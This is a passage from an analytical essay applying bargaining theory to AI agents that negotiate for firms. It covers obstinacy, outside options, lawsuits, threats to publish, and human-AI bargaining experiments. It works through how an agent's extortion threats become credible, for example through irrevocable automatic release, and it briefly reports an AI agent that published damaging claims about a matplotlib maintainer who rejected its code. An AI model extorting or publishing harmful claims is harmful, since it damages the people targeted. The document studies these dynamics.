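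The seller's side therefore has to catch up by conceding immediately with probability 0.9. The remaining 10% of cases include the 1% in which the seller is obstinate. If the seller doesn't concede immediately, the chance that it is obstinate therefore rises from 1% to 10%, and the two sides are level. An ordinary buyer can expect 0.9 × 2,400 + 0.1 × 1,600, or 2,320, and an ordinary seller only 1,600.

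With equal demands and equal patience, side 2 concedes immediately with probability 1 − z2/z1, where z1 and z2 are the probabilities that each side is obstinate and z2 is the smaller. Only the ratio matters, so probabilities of one in a thousand and one in ten thousand would also give 0.9. This is a disadvantage for a principal whose agent runs on a model known for giving way. The agent may concede almost every time, even to an opponent that is very unlikely to be obstinate, because the agent's own refusals are even less believable.

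The buyer's side can lose this advantage by demanding too much. If it demanded 0.8 instead of 0.6, with the same 10% chance of being obstinate, it would concede at 5% a month and the seller's side at 10%. Each side would then need 46 months to convince the other that it is obstinate. The seller's side would no longer have to concede at the start, and the buyer's expected gain would fall from 2,320 to 1,600. The seller's side would get only 800 by accepting the new demand, so it would lose little by waiting, and the buyer's refusals would take longer to convince it.

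Abreu and Gul also found that, once the sides have made their opening demands, the result doesn't depend on the rules for making offers, as long as both sides can make them often. If obstinacy is very unlikely and obstinate types might make many different demands, the two sides split the surplus in inverse proportion to their impatience, as in Rubinstein's game. Software that lets agents bargain faster doesn't shorten the contest, however, because a refusal is evidence of obstinacy only to the extent that the side refusing loses by waiting. If the only cost of delay were interest at 5% a year, the contest with demands of 0.6 could last 23 years.

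### Leaving as an answer to obstinacy

A side facing a possibly obstinate opponent can leave instead of waiting or conceding. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) showed that outside options can cancel the effect of obstinacy if leaving is better than accepting the inflexible demand.

In the example with demands of 0.6, conceding gives the seller's side 1,600. If a second buyer would give it 1,800, it will leave rather than concede, so a buyer who pretends to be obstinate can only drive it away. In equilibrium, each side reveals that it is ordinary as soon as it can. Compte and Jehiel reached a similar conclusion for cases where only one side has an outside option, or where the option becomes available later.

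Under the outside-option principle, a seller who gets 2,000 by bargaining would gain nothing from having an alternative worth 1,800. But if the buyer may be obstinate, that alternative protects the seller from a much worse result.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types*, tested the idea in an experiment. Outside options reduced imitation of obstinate types and led to timely agreements, but only when participants shared a belief about what counted as obstinate. Without that shared belief, a target may not be able to tell a firm limit from an ordinary opening demand, and so doesn't know when to leave.

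### How often others must recognise the threatener

These models explain why a record can be valuable, but whether a particular threat is credible depends on the size of R. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose the buyer's firm expects to negotiate again, and a record of carrying out threats would gain it g in each later deal if the other side recognised it. Let ρ be the chance of being recognised, and let δ be the value of each deal relative to the one before, allowing for the chance that no further deal takes place. Then

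R = ρ(δg + δ²g + δ³g + …) = ρδg/(1 − δ).

With g at 50 and δ at 0.9, R is 450ρ. Carrying out the threat costs 200, so the firm has reason to do it only if ρ is at least 200/450, or about 0.44.

| δ | Later deals, in effect: δ/(1 − δ) | R if others always recognise the firm | Lowest ρ that justifies a cost of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 450 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 950 | 0.21 |
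| 0.99 | 99 | 4,950 | 0.04 |

The 200 is the cost of the campaign alone, assuming that the two firms can still trade at 8,000 afterwards. If carrying out the threat also destroys that deal, the buyer's firm loses another 2,000 and the cost rises to 2,200. At a δ of 0.9, no amount of recognition would then justify carrying out the threat. At a δ of 0.99, the firm would need a ρ of 0.44.

For an AI agent, ρ depends on what the record is attached to. If the agent negotiates under a temporary account that nobody can connect to the firm, ρ is zero and the threat is not credible, however many deals the firm expects to make. If it uses the firm's name, its threats can be as credible as an employee's, and identity systems for agents could have the same effect. A record attached to the underlying language model is less useful. Carrying out one threat barely changes the reputation of a model with thousands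 of users, so a principal that pays 200 to do so gains very little. The principal also benefits when other users' agents carry out their threats, whether or not its own agent does.

### Commitment through readable code

Software can also make a threat credible without a record of past behavior, if the target can read the program that will decide what the threatener does.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who submit programs to act for them, where each program can read the others. In one example, two users decide whether to open their disk space to the public. Each does best by withholding its own space while the other shares, but both prefer mutual sharing to mutual withholding. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the users choose directly and only once, both withhold. If each instead submits a program that shares only when the other program's text is identical to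 its own, the texts match and both share. If one user submits a different program, the other's program withholds, so the first user does no better than under mutual withholding.

Unlike the punishments in the reputation models, the punishment in this example is credible because nobody can reconsider once the users have submitted their programs. The seller's threat to scrap the machine failed because the seller could change its mind after a refusal, but a submitted program would scrap it.

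Tennenholtz's general theorem covers any achievable result that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to hurt it as much as possible. The players all submit the same program, which plays the agreed strategy if all the texts match and punishes any player whose text differs. The theorem doesn't determine which result the players will reach, so programs could settle the sale of the machine at 6,100 or at 9,900. The same mechanism that allows cooperation without trust can also support extortion. If the buyer's program can launch the campaign that costs the seller 3,000, then in one equilibrium the seller gives up the machine for 3,500, taking a loss of 2,500 to avoid the larger loss from the campaign.

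Comparing texts is also fragile, since two programs that behave identically will punish each other if one contains an extra comment. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria based on such comparisons "very brittle". They study programs that run their opponents' code instead, and so respond the same way to opponents that behave the same way.

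Either method requires that the code a party reads is the code that runs. In Tennenholtz's model a shared computer guarantees this, but two firms that run their agents on their own servers have no such guarantee. The buyer's firm could show the seller a program that always carries out its threats while running another that never does.

### Whether a system prompt is a commitment

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, is the closest thing most AI agents have to a readable program. A principal could write "never pay more than 7,000" or "if the seller refuses, publish the claims" into the prompt and show it to the other side.

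Schelling wanted an agent's instructions to be hard to change and visible to the other side. A system prompt is usually hard for the agent to change, so an agent that says it has no authority to pay more may be telling the truth. But the principal can rewrite the prompt in seconds or start a new session with a different one. Schelling's messenger was convincing because his principal was too far away to reach before time ran out. It is also hard to make the instructions visible, because a bluffing agent can paste the same text into the conversation as an honest one.

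Even a prompt that the target could verify would be a weaker commitment than one of Tennenholtz's programs. Those programs specify an action, or exact probabilities of different actions, for every case. A language model interprets its instructions, and may act differently on another run or after hearing a clever argument. Schelling described how a negotiator can release an opponent from a commitment by showing that it doesn't apply to the current case. A model instructed never to pay more than 7,000 for the machine may still agree when a seller asks for 7,000 for the machine and another 800 for delivery.

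A verified prompt could still be only a partial commitment, because the agent may not always carry out its threat. A seller's side with access to the prompt and the same model could rehearse the negotiation many times and count how often the buyer's agent followed through. If it did so in 60 runs out of 100, the seller's side would estimate q, the chance that the threat is real, at about 0.6. With 3,000 at stake, the seller's side should give up 1,400 if q is at least 0.47, so it should concede here even though the agent backed down in 40 of the 100 runs.

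Ordinary software around the model can bind a principal more firmly than the prompt can. A marketplace that hosted both agents could publish each side's price limit, block changes until the talks ended and reject any contract outside those limits. This would commit a buyer to a maximum price, but both sides would have to trust the marketplace, as Tennenholtz's players trust the shared computer. Committing the buyer to a harmful act is harder, because a program would need the power to carry out the act, the principal would have to be unable to stop it, and a marketplace has little reason to run such a program.

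Targets can also commit themselves. Schelling observed that trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and automobiles are protected from threats about other tariffs, because they cannot take such threats into account. A firm could similarly give its agent software that visibly discards any message unrelated to the machine. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, are a related defence. The firm has to adopt its defence before the other side commits itself, since disbelieving the threat after that only ensures that both sides get hurt. Discarding messages also protects only the agent, and a threatener who cannot reach the agent can send the same message to its principal.

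## Bargaining theory on threats to sue or to publish damaging claims

A firm can have its agent discard threatening messages, but it cannot safely ignore a lawsuit, because the plaintiff usually wins by default if the firm does not respond. A threat to sue can also be more credible than a threat to publish, because the threatener may still win money in court after the target refuses to pay.

### The room for a settlement

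Suppose the buyer's firm has paid for the machine and finds that it doesn't work. It claims 10,000, the value of a working machine to it, and has a 40% chance of winning in court. A lawsuit would cost each side 5,000. Let W be the award, p the plaintiff's chance of winning, and cp and cd the legal costs of the plaintiff and the defendant. By going to court, the plaintiff expects to gain

pW − cp,

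and the defendant expects to lose

pW + cd.

If the plaintiff is willing to go to court, both sides prefer a settlement to a trial when the amount is more than the plaintiff expects to net at trial and less than the defendant expects to lose, including legal costs. Daughety and Reinganum (2012), in *Settlement*, give an example with an expected award of 50 and costs of 10 for each side. The plaintiff will accept 40 or more, and the defendant will pay up to 60. A defendant who can make a single final offer pays 40, a plaintiff who can do so gets 60, and the Nash bargaining solution is 50.

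By settling, the two sides save legal costs and divide the savings, so only costs they can still avoid matter. Halfway through a trial, they have already spent much of the money and have less to gain from a settlement.

In this model nobody goes to court, but cases can go to trial if one side knows more than the other. In another version of the example, the plaintiff knows whether its damages are 25 or 75, while the defendant thinks the two amounts are equally likely. If the defendant can make only one offer, its best offer is 15. Only plaintiffs with the smaller damages accept, so half the cases go to trial.

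In the dispute over the machine, the expected award is 4,000. The seller's side would lose 9,000 on average in court, so it has good reason to avoid a trial, but the buyer's side would lose 1,000 by suing. If all the costs come at once and the seller knows these figures, the threat to sue is no more credible than the threat to scrap the machine. The seller can refuse to pay anything, because the buyer's side will then drop the claim.

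### Lawsuits that cost more than they are worth

Defendants sometimes pay to settle claims that would cost the plaintiff more to litigate than the plaintiff expects to win. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) reviews several explanations, including uncertainty about the claim and the order in which the two sides have to spend money.

In *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, Bebchuk (1987) considered a defendant who cannot tell whether the plaintiff would go to court. Suppose some buyers who threaten to sue have strong evidence and an 80% chance of winning. Each would gain 3,000 by suing, and the seller's side would lose 13,000. If the seller's side thinks at least 23% of the buyers who threaten to sue have strong evidence, it should offer 3,000 to settle, which buyers with weak evidence can also accept.

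A second explanation works even when both sides know everything about the claim. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, pointed out that plaintiffs pay for lawsuits gradually and can stop partway through. Suppose the lawsuit over the machine has two stages, each costing 2,500 a side. After the first stage, the buyer's side would continue, because it could spend another 2,500 to win 4,000 on average, a gain of 1,500. Continuing would cost the seller's side 6,500. With equal bargaining power, they settle halfway between 1,500 and 6,500, at 4,000.

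Reasoning back to the start, the buyer's side sees that spending 2,500 on the first stage would lead to a settlement of 4,000, so it would begin the lawsuit if the seller refused to pay. The seller's side foresees this. At the outset, the buyer's side would accept anything above 1,500 and the seller's side would pay up to 6,500, so they settle for 4,000 before either has spent anything.

The threat works here as long as neither stage costs more than 4,000. If the first stage cost 4,500 and the second 500, the buyer's side would not begin, because it would spend 4,500 to reach a settlement of 4,000. If the costs were reversed, it could begin cheaply but would have no reason to finish. *On Divisibility and Credibility* (Bebchuk, 1996) showed that dividing the costs more finely can help the plaintiff and never hurts it.

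Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007) argue in *Advantage Defendant* that the result depends on an unrealistic model of bargaining. Bebchuk assumed that after each stage one side, chosen at random, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. But a plaintiff who makes a demand has to wait for an answer, and the answer can be a counter-offer. After the first stage, the seller's side could answer every demand by offering 1,500. The buyer's side would get no more than that by continuing the lawsuit, so by the outside-option principle it cannot credibly insist on more. Because 1,500 doesn't cover the 2,500 cost of the first stage, the buyer's side never starts the lawsuit, and the seller pays nothing.

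The disagreement is about whether either side can make a last offer. Daughety and Reinganum note that most settlement models include a final chance to negotiate, since cases eventually reach a court date. An offer that arrives just before a deadline leaves no time for a reply, and an AI agent could time one to the second. If both sides are equally able to make such an offer, Bebchuk's 4,000 is a reasonable prediction. If they can keep exchanging offers until the buyer's side decides whether to spend more, Schwartz and Wickelgren's prediction of zero is more convincing.

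Schwartz and Wickelgren also found that spreading costs out can help a defendant. In their example, a claim is worth 200 to the plaintiff, and the defendant has a defence that would reduce it to 100 at a cost of 140 to each side. The defendant would not pay 140 at once to save 100. But if the defence has two stages of 70, a defendant that has paid for the first would pay another 70 to save 100. The plaintiff would then have to spend 70 more to win 100, so it would settle for 30. Reaching that point costs the plaintiff 70, which is more than the settlement, so it drops the claim.

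New information can make a threat to sue credible under either account. Grundfest and Huang (2006), in *The Unexpected Value of Litigation*, compare a lawsuit to a research project that a firm can abandon after disappointing results. Suppose that the first stage of the lawsuit over the machine includes an expert's report, which will either raise the buyer's chance of winning to 80% or reduce it to zero. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 40%. The buyer's side spends 2,500 to get the report, and half the time it spends another 2,500 to win 8,000 on average. Its expected gain is

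0.5 × (8,000 − 2,500) − 2,500 = 250.

A lawsuit that would lose the buyer 1,000 if they had to finish it is therefore worth starting, even if the seller never offers to settle. But information can also hurt the plaintiff. In one of Grundfest and Huang's examples, news of moderate importance reduces the settlement from 100 to 90, because the plaintiff would give up after bad news.

### Making the defendant spend first

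A plaintiff can also gain from a nearly hopeless claim if the defendant has to spend money before the plaintiff does. Rosenberg and Shavell's *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (1985) describes a plaintiff with a 1% chance of winning 1,000. Filing the claim costs 25, and taking it to trial would cost another 100. The defendant loses 1,000 by default if it ignores the claim, and defending itself costs 200. The plaintiff files and demands 180. Both sides know that the plaintiff would withdraw if the defendant fought the claim, but the defendant pays the 180 because fighting would cost 200.

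After filing, the plaintiff doesn't have to do anything costly to carry out the threat, because the defendant will lose automatically unless it acts. A default judgment is therefore more like the chance arrival of the honest policeman in Muthoo's example than the corrupt policeman's threat to report the thief.

Rosenberg and Shavell found that such claims disappear if the loser has to pay both sides' legal costs, because the defendant can fight the claim and recover its 200. But the rule also makes plaintiffs with strong claims more willing to go to trial (those with more than a 50% chance of winning, when both sides' costs are equal). And it protects a defendant only if the defendant can collect its costs, which may be difficult when an AI agent has filed on behalf of a firm with no assets.

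A defendant that expects many similar claims has other protection. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, 1,000 claims share evidence that costs 20,000 to prepare, and each costs another 50 to defend. Defending a claim then costs 70 on average, so a plaintiff whose filing costs exceed 70 has no reason to file. The defendant may also fight one claim at a loss to deter the next plaintiff, so its threat to defend can depend on its record of fighting claims even when the threat to sue does not depend on the plaintiff's record.

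### When an agent makes suing cheap

Suppose an AI agent prepares most of the buyer's case and cuts the buyer's legal costs from 5,000 to 1,000. The suit is now worth 3,000, so the buyer's side would go to court if the seller refused. The threat no longer depends on stages or on the seller's uncertainty, and in Schelling's terms it is now a warning.

If the seller's costs remain at 5,000, any settlement between 3,000 and 9,000 is better for both sides than a trial. If the seller also uses an agent and its costs fall to 1,000, the upper limit drops to 5,000.

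| Costs of the lawsuit | Value to the buyer if nobody settles | Settlement with equal bargaining power | Settlement under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 a side, all at once | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Two stages of 2,500 a side | −1,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Two stages, with the expert's report after the first | 250 | 4,000 | 250 |
| Buyer 1,000, seller 5,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
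| 1,000 a side | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

Cheaper lawsuits make many small but valid claims worth pursuing. Bad claims also become cheaper to file, but a seller without an agent of its own would still have to spend 5,000 to answer each one.

A plaintiff can weaken a threat to sue by asking for too little, even when suing costs little. Nalebuff (1987), in *Credible Pretrial Negotiation*, studied a plaintiff who learns something about the case when the defendant refuses to settle. Suppose the seller knows its own chance of losing, but the buyer knows only that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80%. The average chance is 40%, so with legal costs of 1,000 the buyer would gain 3,000 on average by suing.

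If the buyer's agent demands 6,000, a seller that expects to be sued for refusing would pay if its chance of losing were above 10%, since a trial would cost it more than 6,000 on average. The sellers that refuse would have an average chance of losing of 5%. Suing them would bring in an average of 500 and cost 1,000, so the buyer's side would have no reason to sue. Sellers that foresee this will also refuse, even if their cases are weak. If the demand is 7,000, sellers with up to a 20% chance of losing refuse. Their average chance of losing is 10%, so the buyer's side breaks even by suing.

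The buyer's agent therefore has to demand at least 7,000 for its threat to be fully credible. If suing cost the buyer 1,500, the minimum would be 8,000. A plaintiff with a weaker threat may have to demand more, which helps explain Nalebuff's finding that a defendant wants the plaintiff's threat to be credible. An agent instructed to open with a modest, friendly demand could undermine its principal's claim.

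### Threats to publish

Now suppose the buyer's agent instead threatens to publish damaging claims about the seller's products unless the seller pays 1,000. Publishing would cost the buyer's side 200 and the seller's side 3,000 in lost trade, the same as the campaign in the earlier example. If the seller refuses, the buyer's side again needs a record worth at least 200 to have a reason to publish.

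The economist Daniel Ellsberg discussed this problem in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a 1959 lecture that RAND, a research institute, later reprinted. He used a simple game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the result or punishes the victim. He described four ways to make the punishment plausible even though it would harm the threatener. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up something they will forfeit if they back down, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational.

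A buyer that would gain from posting a bad review anyway needs none of these, because it is only giving a warning. *Extortion and trade negotiations* counts a situation as extortion only if the threatener would end up worse off by carrying out the threat than by never making it. If a buyer that would gain from posting asks for money, however, the seller may doubt that paying would stop the review.

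Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, model a threatener that cannot commit to carrying out its threat if the victim refuses to pay, or to holding back if the victim pays. The threatener can carry out the threat only once. If doing so would leave the threatener worse off, the victim pays nothing, because it knows the threatener will not go ahead.

If carrying out the threat is profitable, the victim can't prevent it by paying. Suppose that publishing would gain the buyer's side 300, perhaps because the claims would attract customers to another part of its business. In the last month in which the buyer can make a demand, the buyer's side will publish whether or not the seller has paid, so the seller doesn't pay. A month earlier, the buyer's side knows that no further payment is coming, so it would publish then, and the seller again has no reason to pay. The same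 reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the buyer's side publishes at the start and the seller pays nothing.

If there is no last month, regular payments can keep the claims from being published. Suppose a payment is worth 1% less for each month it is delayed. After receiving this month's payment, x, the buyer's side can publish and gain 300 or wait for further payments worth 99x today. It will wait if x is at least about 3. Paying x every month costs the seller 100x in today's money. Publication would cost it 3,000, so it is better off paying if x is below 30. Payments between about 3 and 30 a month can therefore continue indefinitely. A single large payment would not work, because the buyer's side could take the money and then publish.

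This arrangement works only if the threatener will still be there to collect next month. An agent that a firm deletes after one purchase has no future payments to lose. A successor agent could collect the payments if the firm kept the claims and the seller's payment details, but then the firm, rather than the agent, provides the continuity.

### The cost of paying for silence

Even if publishing is costly, a target that believes the threat has to consider what happens after it pays. The threatener still has the claims and can demand more. If the buyer's agent were certain to stop after one payment of 1,000, the seller's side should pay if it thought publication at least one third likely. But suppose that after each payment there is a 60% chance of another demand for the same amount. A seller that keeps paying can then expect to pay

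1,000/(1 − 0.6) = 2,500

in total, ignoring delay. It should pay only if it thinks publication at least 83% likely. If the chance of another demand were above two thirds, the expected payments would exceed the 3,000 at stake, and it should refuse even if it were certain that the buyer would publish.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 can also cost much more than that if it encourages others to make threats. Someone who cannot promise to stop may therefore have to ask for less at first. *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (1998) studies corrupt officials who can demand more once a business has invested. In its simpler model, where businesses have no choice of technology, officials lower their first demand enough that entering the market is still worthwhile for businesses.

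Settling a lawsuit avoids much of this problem. The buyer's firm can sign away its claim, and the seller can rely on a court to enforce the agreement. A promise of silence could also be a contract, but the seller would need to know whom to sue for breaking it, and a court may not enforce an agreement that began with blackmail. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) notes that a victim can also threaten to go to the police. That gives a threatener a reason to hide its identity, which makes its promise of silence even harder to believe.

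### Spite, records and automatic release

Shavell and Spier's result for costly threats would change if refusal gave the threatener a reason to publish. A business owner who resents being turned down may be willing to spend 200 to hurt the seller. But the seller has no reason to pay if the owner would still want to hurt the seller after being paid. Instructing an AI agent to publish only if the seller refuses has the same effect as resentment that ends with payment, provided the seller believes that nobody will change the instruction. Agents may also publish damaging claims without having made a profitable threat, as one did after a maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected its code.

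A record of carrying out threats could make this threat credible too, but to get paid, the buyer also needs a record of staying silent after being paid. Future targets can easily see that a threatener published its claims, but they may never learn that it kept quiet, because a victim who paid for silence is unlikely to say so publicly. The buyer could build both records under a lasting pseudonym without revealing the principal's legal name.

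Automatic release can make a threat to publish credible even if the agent has no record of publishing. Suppose the buyer's agent has already spent the 200 and set a program to post the claims on Friday unless the agent cancels. Publishing after a refusal then requires no further spending, but if the claims could bring a lawsuit for 1,000 in damages, the buyer's side would still want to cancel. In that case, the threat is credible only if the buyer's side cannot cancel, for example because someone else controls the program and will stop it only after payment. Ellsberg described this kind of irrevocable binding, and it would work even for an agent with no past or future dealings. But the program determines only what happens on Friday. The agent or its principal may keep a copy of the claims and set up another release a month later.

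A threat to publish depends more on the threatener's lasting identity than a threat to sue does. To sue, a firm must be recognised by the court and exist long enough to collect the award, but it doesn't need to have sued before or expect to sue again. Even when a lawsuit would lose money, the firm may be able to make its threat credible without a record of its own. Citing earlier research, Grundfest and Huang mention that it can pay a lawyer part of the cost in advance or hire one with a reputation for pursuing such claims. If the buyer's firm has already paid 1,500 of its 5,000 in legal costs, continuing the lawsuit is worth 500.

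If publishing would be costly for the agent making the threat, the seller should believe the threat only if the agent has a record of carrying out such threats, is spiteful, or has set up a release it can't revoke. The seller also needs some reason to think that paying will keep the agent silent. An anonymous agent that sets up an automatic release and then disappears may convince the seller that publication is coming, but the seller then has nobody to hold to a promise of silence. With a lawsuit, if the buyer's firm deletes its agent after the purchase, another agent can still pursue the claim for 1,000, and the suit is still worth 3,000.

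## Experiments with human negotiators

These models assume that negotiators work out what would happen after a refusal and care only about their own gains. People often do neither, so an AI agent that ignores a good alternative, or punishes a low offer at its own expense, may just be behaving as people do.

### Alternatives and the equal split

The laboratory deals in *An Outside Option Experiment* fitted the outside-option principle well, but they are weaker evidence of strategic thinking than they seem. When both sides are equally patient and the buyer's alternative to a deal is worth less than half the surplus, the principle predicts an equal split, which people might also choose because it seems fair. The two explanations predict different deals only when the alternative is worth more than half. For example, if the surplus is 4,000 and the alternative is worth 2,600, the principle gives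 the buyer 2,600, while an equal split gives 2,000.

In experiments where participants can bargain however they like, equal division is often the most common agreement, and some participants accept it even though they would have got more without a deal. They had a credible threat to leave and didn't use it. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, call it a recurring puzzle that people exploit a strong bargaining position less than theory predicts. Participants in their experiment earned their fallback payoffs, whereas most earlier experimenters had assigned them.

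Later experiments also match the theory's predictions better in direction than in size. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, review an experiment by Weg and colleagues in which changes in outside options moved people's demands in the predicted direction, but they still differed systematically from the predicted levels. They also cite work by Heggedal and McKay, who found that changing the discount factors had only small and mixed effects. The language models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* followed the theory more closely on this point.

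### The power to do harm

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published an experiment on what happens when negotiators can hurt each other. Two players ran trucking companies, Acme and Bolt, and earned more the faster their trucks arrived. The shortest route included a one-lane road that the trucks had to travel in opposite directions, so one had to wait for the other. Each player could take a longer route instead, but lost money on it.

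Some pairs had no way to threaten each other. In others, only Acme controlled a gate on the road, and in the rest both players had gates. As Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains, Acme could close its gate when Bolt tried to use the road, force Bolt to back up, then reopen the gate and drive through. Sixteen pairs played each version for twenty trips. Their average total profits, in cents, were as follows.

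| Version | Acme | Bolt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | +122 | +81 | +203 |
| Acme has a gate | −119 | −287 | −406 |
| Both have gates | −407 | −469 | −875 |

Nash's model of binding threats predicts that a gate will change how the players divide the profit but not the total, because they reach a deal and nobody carries out a threat. The prediction about the division held up fairly well, as Acme's lead over Bolt grew from 41 cents to 168 when only Acme had a gate. But the total fell sharply, and Acme ended up 241 cents worse off than without its gate. In *The Face of Bargaining*, agreement was likewise hardest to reach when both players could threaten and somewhat easier when only one could. Players maximized their payoffs only when neither could threaten.

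Models of obstinacy can explain some of these losses. If each player thinks the other might give in, both may keep their trucks on the road while their profits shrink. Anger may also have prolonged the conflict, since a player who has just been forced to reverse may want to retaliate regardless of the loss. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the players were competing for imaginary money, so they lost no real money by acting out of spite.

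The experiment also does not show that threatening words are harmful, because closing a gate was itself damaging, and a player could close one without announcing it first. The closest comparison among AI agents is an agent with a tool that can hurt the other side, such as an account it can use to publish claims.

### Threats in words

*Not All Threats are Created Equal* (Sinaceur and Neale, 2005) reports experiments on two features of a threat that most of the models ignore, its timing and whether it is explicit or implied. Both could affect credibility. A negotiator who says "I will leave unless you pay 9,000" has more to lose by backing down than one who mentions having other options, but the vaguer threat is easier to ignore.

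Sinaceur, Neale and three other researchers later compared threats with displays of anger. In *Hot or cold* (Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2011), participants negotiated by computer and received either angry or threatening messages from a simulated counterpart. In the first of three experiments, anger won concessions because participants took it as a sign of a threat. In the second, an outright threat won larger concessions than anger did, partly because participants thought a counterpart who made threats was more poised, meaning confident and in control. The third found the same advantage for threats when participants had an attractive alternative to a deal. Neale concluded that anger "isn't as effective as a simple threat", and Krakovsky (2012) summarises the advice as making overt, well-timed threats.

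The theory can easily accommodate the first result. Anger suggests that the speaker might get some satisfaction from doing harm, which would raise *b*, the direct benefit of carrying out a threat. A target who notices this should raise *q*, their estimate of the chance that the threat is real.

Participants gave more to calm speakers, which is harder to explain. A calm speaker shows fewer signs of the spite that would make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the speaker too. Participants may have taken calmness as evidence that the speaker had a good alternative or had already decided what to do. Language models can easily produce calm threats whatever their principals' position, so a target who relies on tone is easy to bluff.

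These experiments don't show that targets with good alternatives should fear threats. The third compared threats with anger, so a good alternative could have reduced concessions to both.

### Obstinate bargainers in the laboratory

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in which ordinary bargainers imitate obstinate ones. They introduced bargainers who never changed their demand and observed how the other participants responded.

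The central prediction held, as participants copied the obstinate demands and so gained an unearned reputation for toughness. Some instead opened with a demand low enough to satisfy an obstinate opponent. The model again predicted the direction of behavior better than the amounts. Participants held out for longer than it predicts and made aggressive demands too often, even though overdemanding lowers payoffs in the model.

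Willingness to imitate also depends on who is bargaining and what the other side knows about them. Malik, Mihm and colleagues used the same model in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information* and found that men were more likely than women to imitate obstinate types when participants did not know each other's gender, but that the difference disappeared when they did. Abreu and Gul's equations do not explain this, since knowing an opponent's gender changes neither the surplus nor the cost of waiting. Whether the opponent is a person or an AI might matter in the same way.

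### People bargaining with an AI

Fu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with 78 participants at the University of Osaka, most of them undergraduates. Each participant played ten rounds of a bargaining game over 100 points, and one round, chosen at random, determined their pay. A third bargained with each other. Another third bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, and knew that nobody would receive the AI's points. The rest also faced GPT-5.4, but each had an even chance of being paid based on what an AI agent had earned from another participant, so the AI's earnings could benefit a person.

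The first player made an offer, the second could refuse and make a counter-offer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each of these refusals reduced the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%. If the second player refused the final offer, both got nothing.

Backward induction predicts a very unequal split. At the last stage, the second player should accept almost nothing, so the first can expect nearly all of the 100 points. One stage earlier, the second player must therefore offer 60, because 60 points then are worth as much to the first player as 100 a stage later. That leaves the second player 40, which are worth only 16 at the start, so the first player should open by offering 16 and the second should accept.

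| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI whose earnings could benefit a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Offers of exactly 50, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered an AI 3.5 points less than they offered a person. That difference is small compared with the gap between their offers and the theory's prediction of 16, which was at least 22 points in all three versions. If AI agents also offer well above 16 in a game like this, that alone doesn't distinguish them from people.

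Refusing an offer in this game amounts to carrying out a small threat. In the second version, people who refused GPT-5.4's opening offer always made a counteroffer that would have left them worse off than accepting, even if the AI had agreed to it. Almost all of its opening offers were 40 points, and people who refused proposed to keep about 81 points on average, which were worth only about 32 after the delay. When the opponent was human, 11 of 15 refusals came with a counteroffer that was worse for the refuser in this way.

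Participants could not have built a useful reputation with the AI by refusing its offers, because it kept no memory between rounds. Some may have wanted to punish it, but those who faced an AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who faced a person, and by the later rounds they accepted nearly all of its offers below 50. This suggests that some early refusals were mistakes about the cost of delay. In the second half of the experiment, participants were more likely to refuse a low offer from a person than one from an AI with no human beneficiary. Those who bargained with people were also more likely to say they had retaliated against unfair offers.

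Earlier work on this point is inconsistent. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected bad offers from an AI more often than similar ones from a person.

GPT-5.4 also turned down 41 human opening offers in the two versions, and in 40 of those cases its counter-offer would have left it with less than the offer it refused. It typically asked for about 42 points, which would be worth only 17 after the delay. A person who assumed the model would accept 16 would often have been wrong. Its refusals were credible in the sense that it carried them out, although backward induction gives no reason to expect them.

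The clearest effect of a human beneficiary was that people were less willing to refuse a low offer when refusing might cost someone else money. They didn't make better offers themselves. Acceptance rose to 97.6%, but this figure is less certain than it would be if each response came from a different person, because only 26 people faced this version and each responded to about five opening offers. The researchers never told participants directly that refusing could hurt another person. Most understood the payment rule anyway, but many said it had little influence on their decisions.

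A person may therefore hesitate to carry out a threat against an AI agent if they realise that its principal will bear the harm. The person's threat to walk away would then be less credible, and the agent could improve its position by mentioning whom it works for. This remains a prediction, because nobody in the experiment could make an explicit threat or do any harm beyond refusing a deal. It may not apply when people are angry at a large company, which attracts less sympathy than another student.

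### When the opponent is only labelled an AI

Part of the difference in offers could come from how the AI bargains. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, removed that possibility by using only human players and presenting some of them to their opponents as AI. They analyzed data from 2,234 participants, who had to divide 12 points in groups of three over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing.

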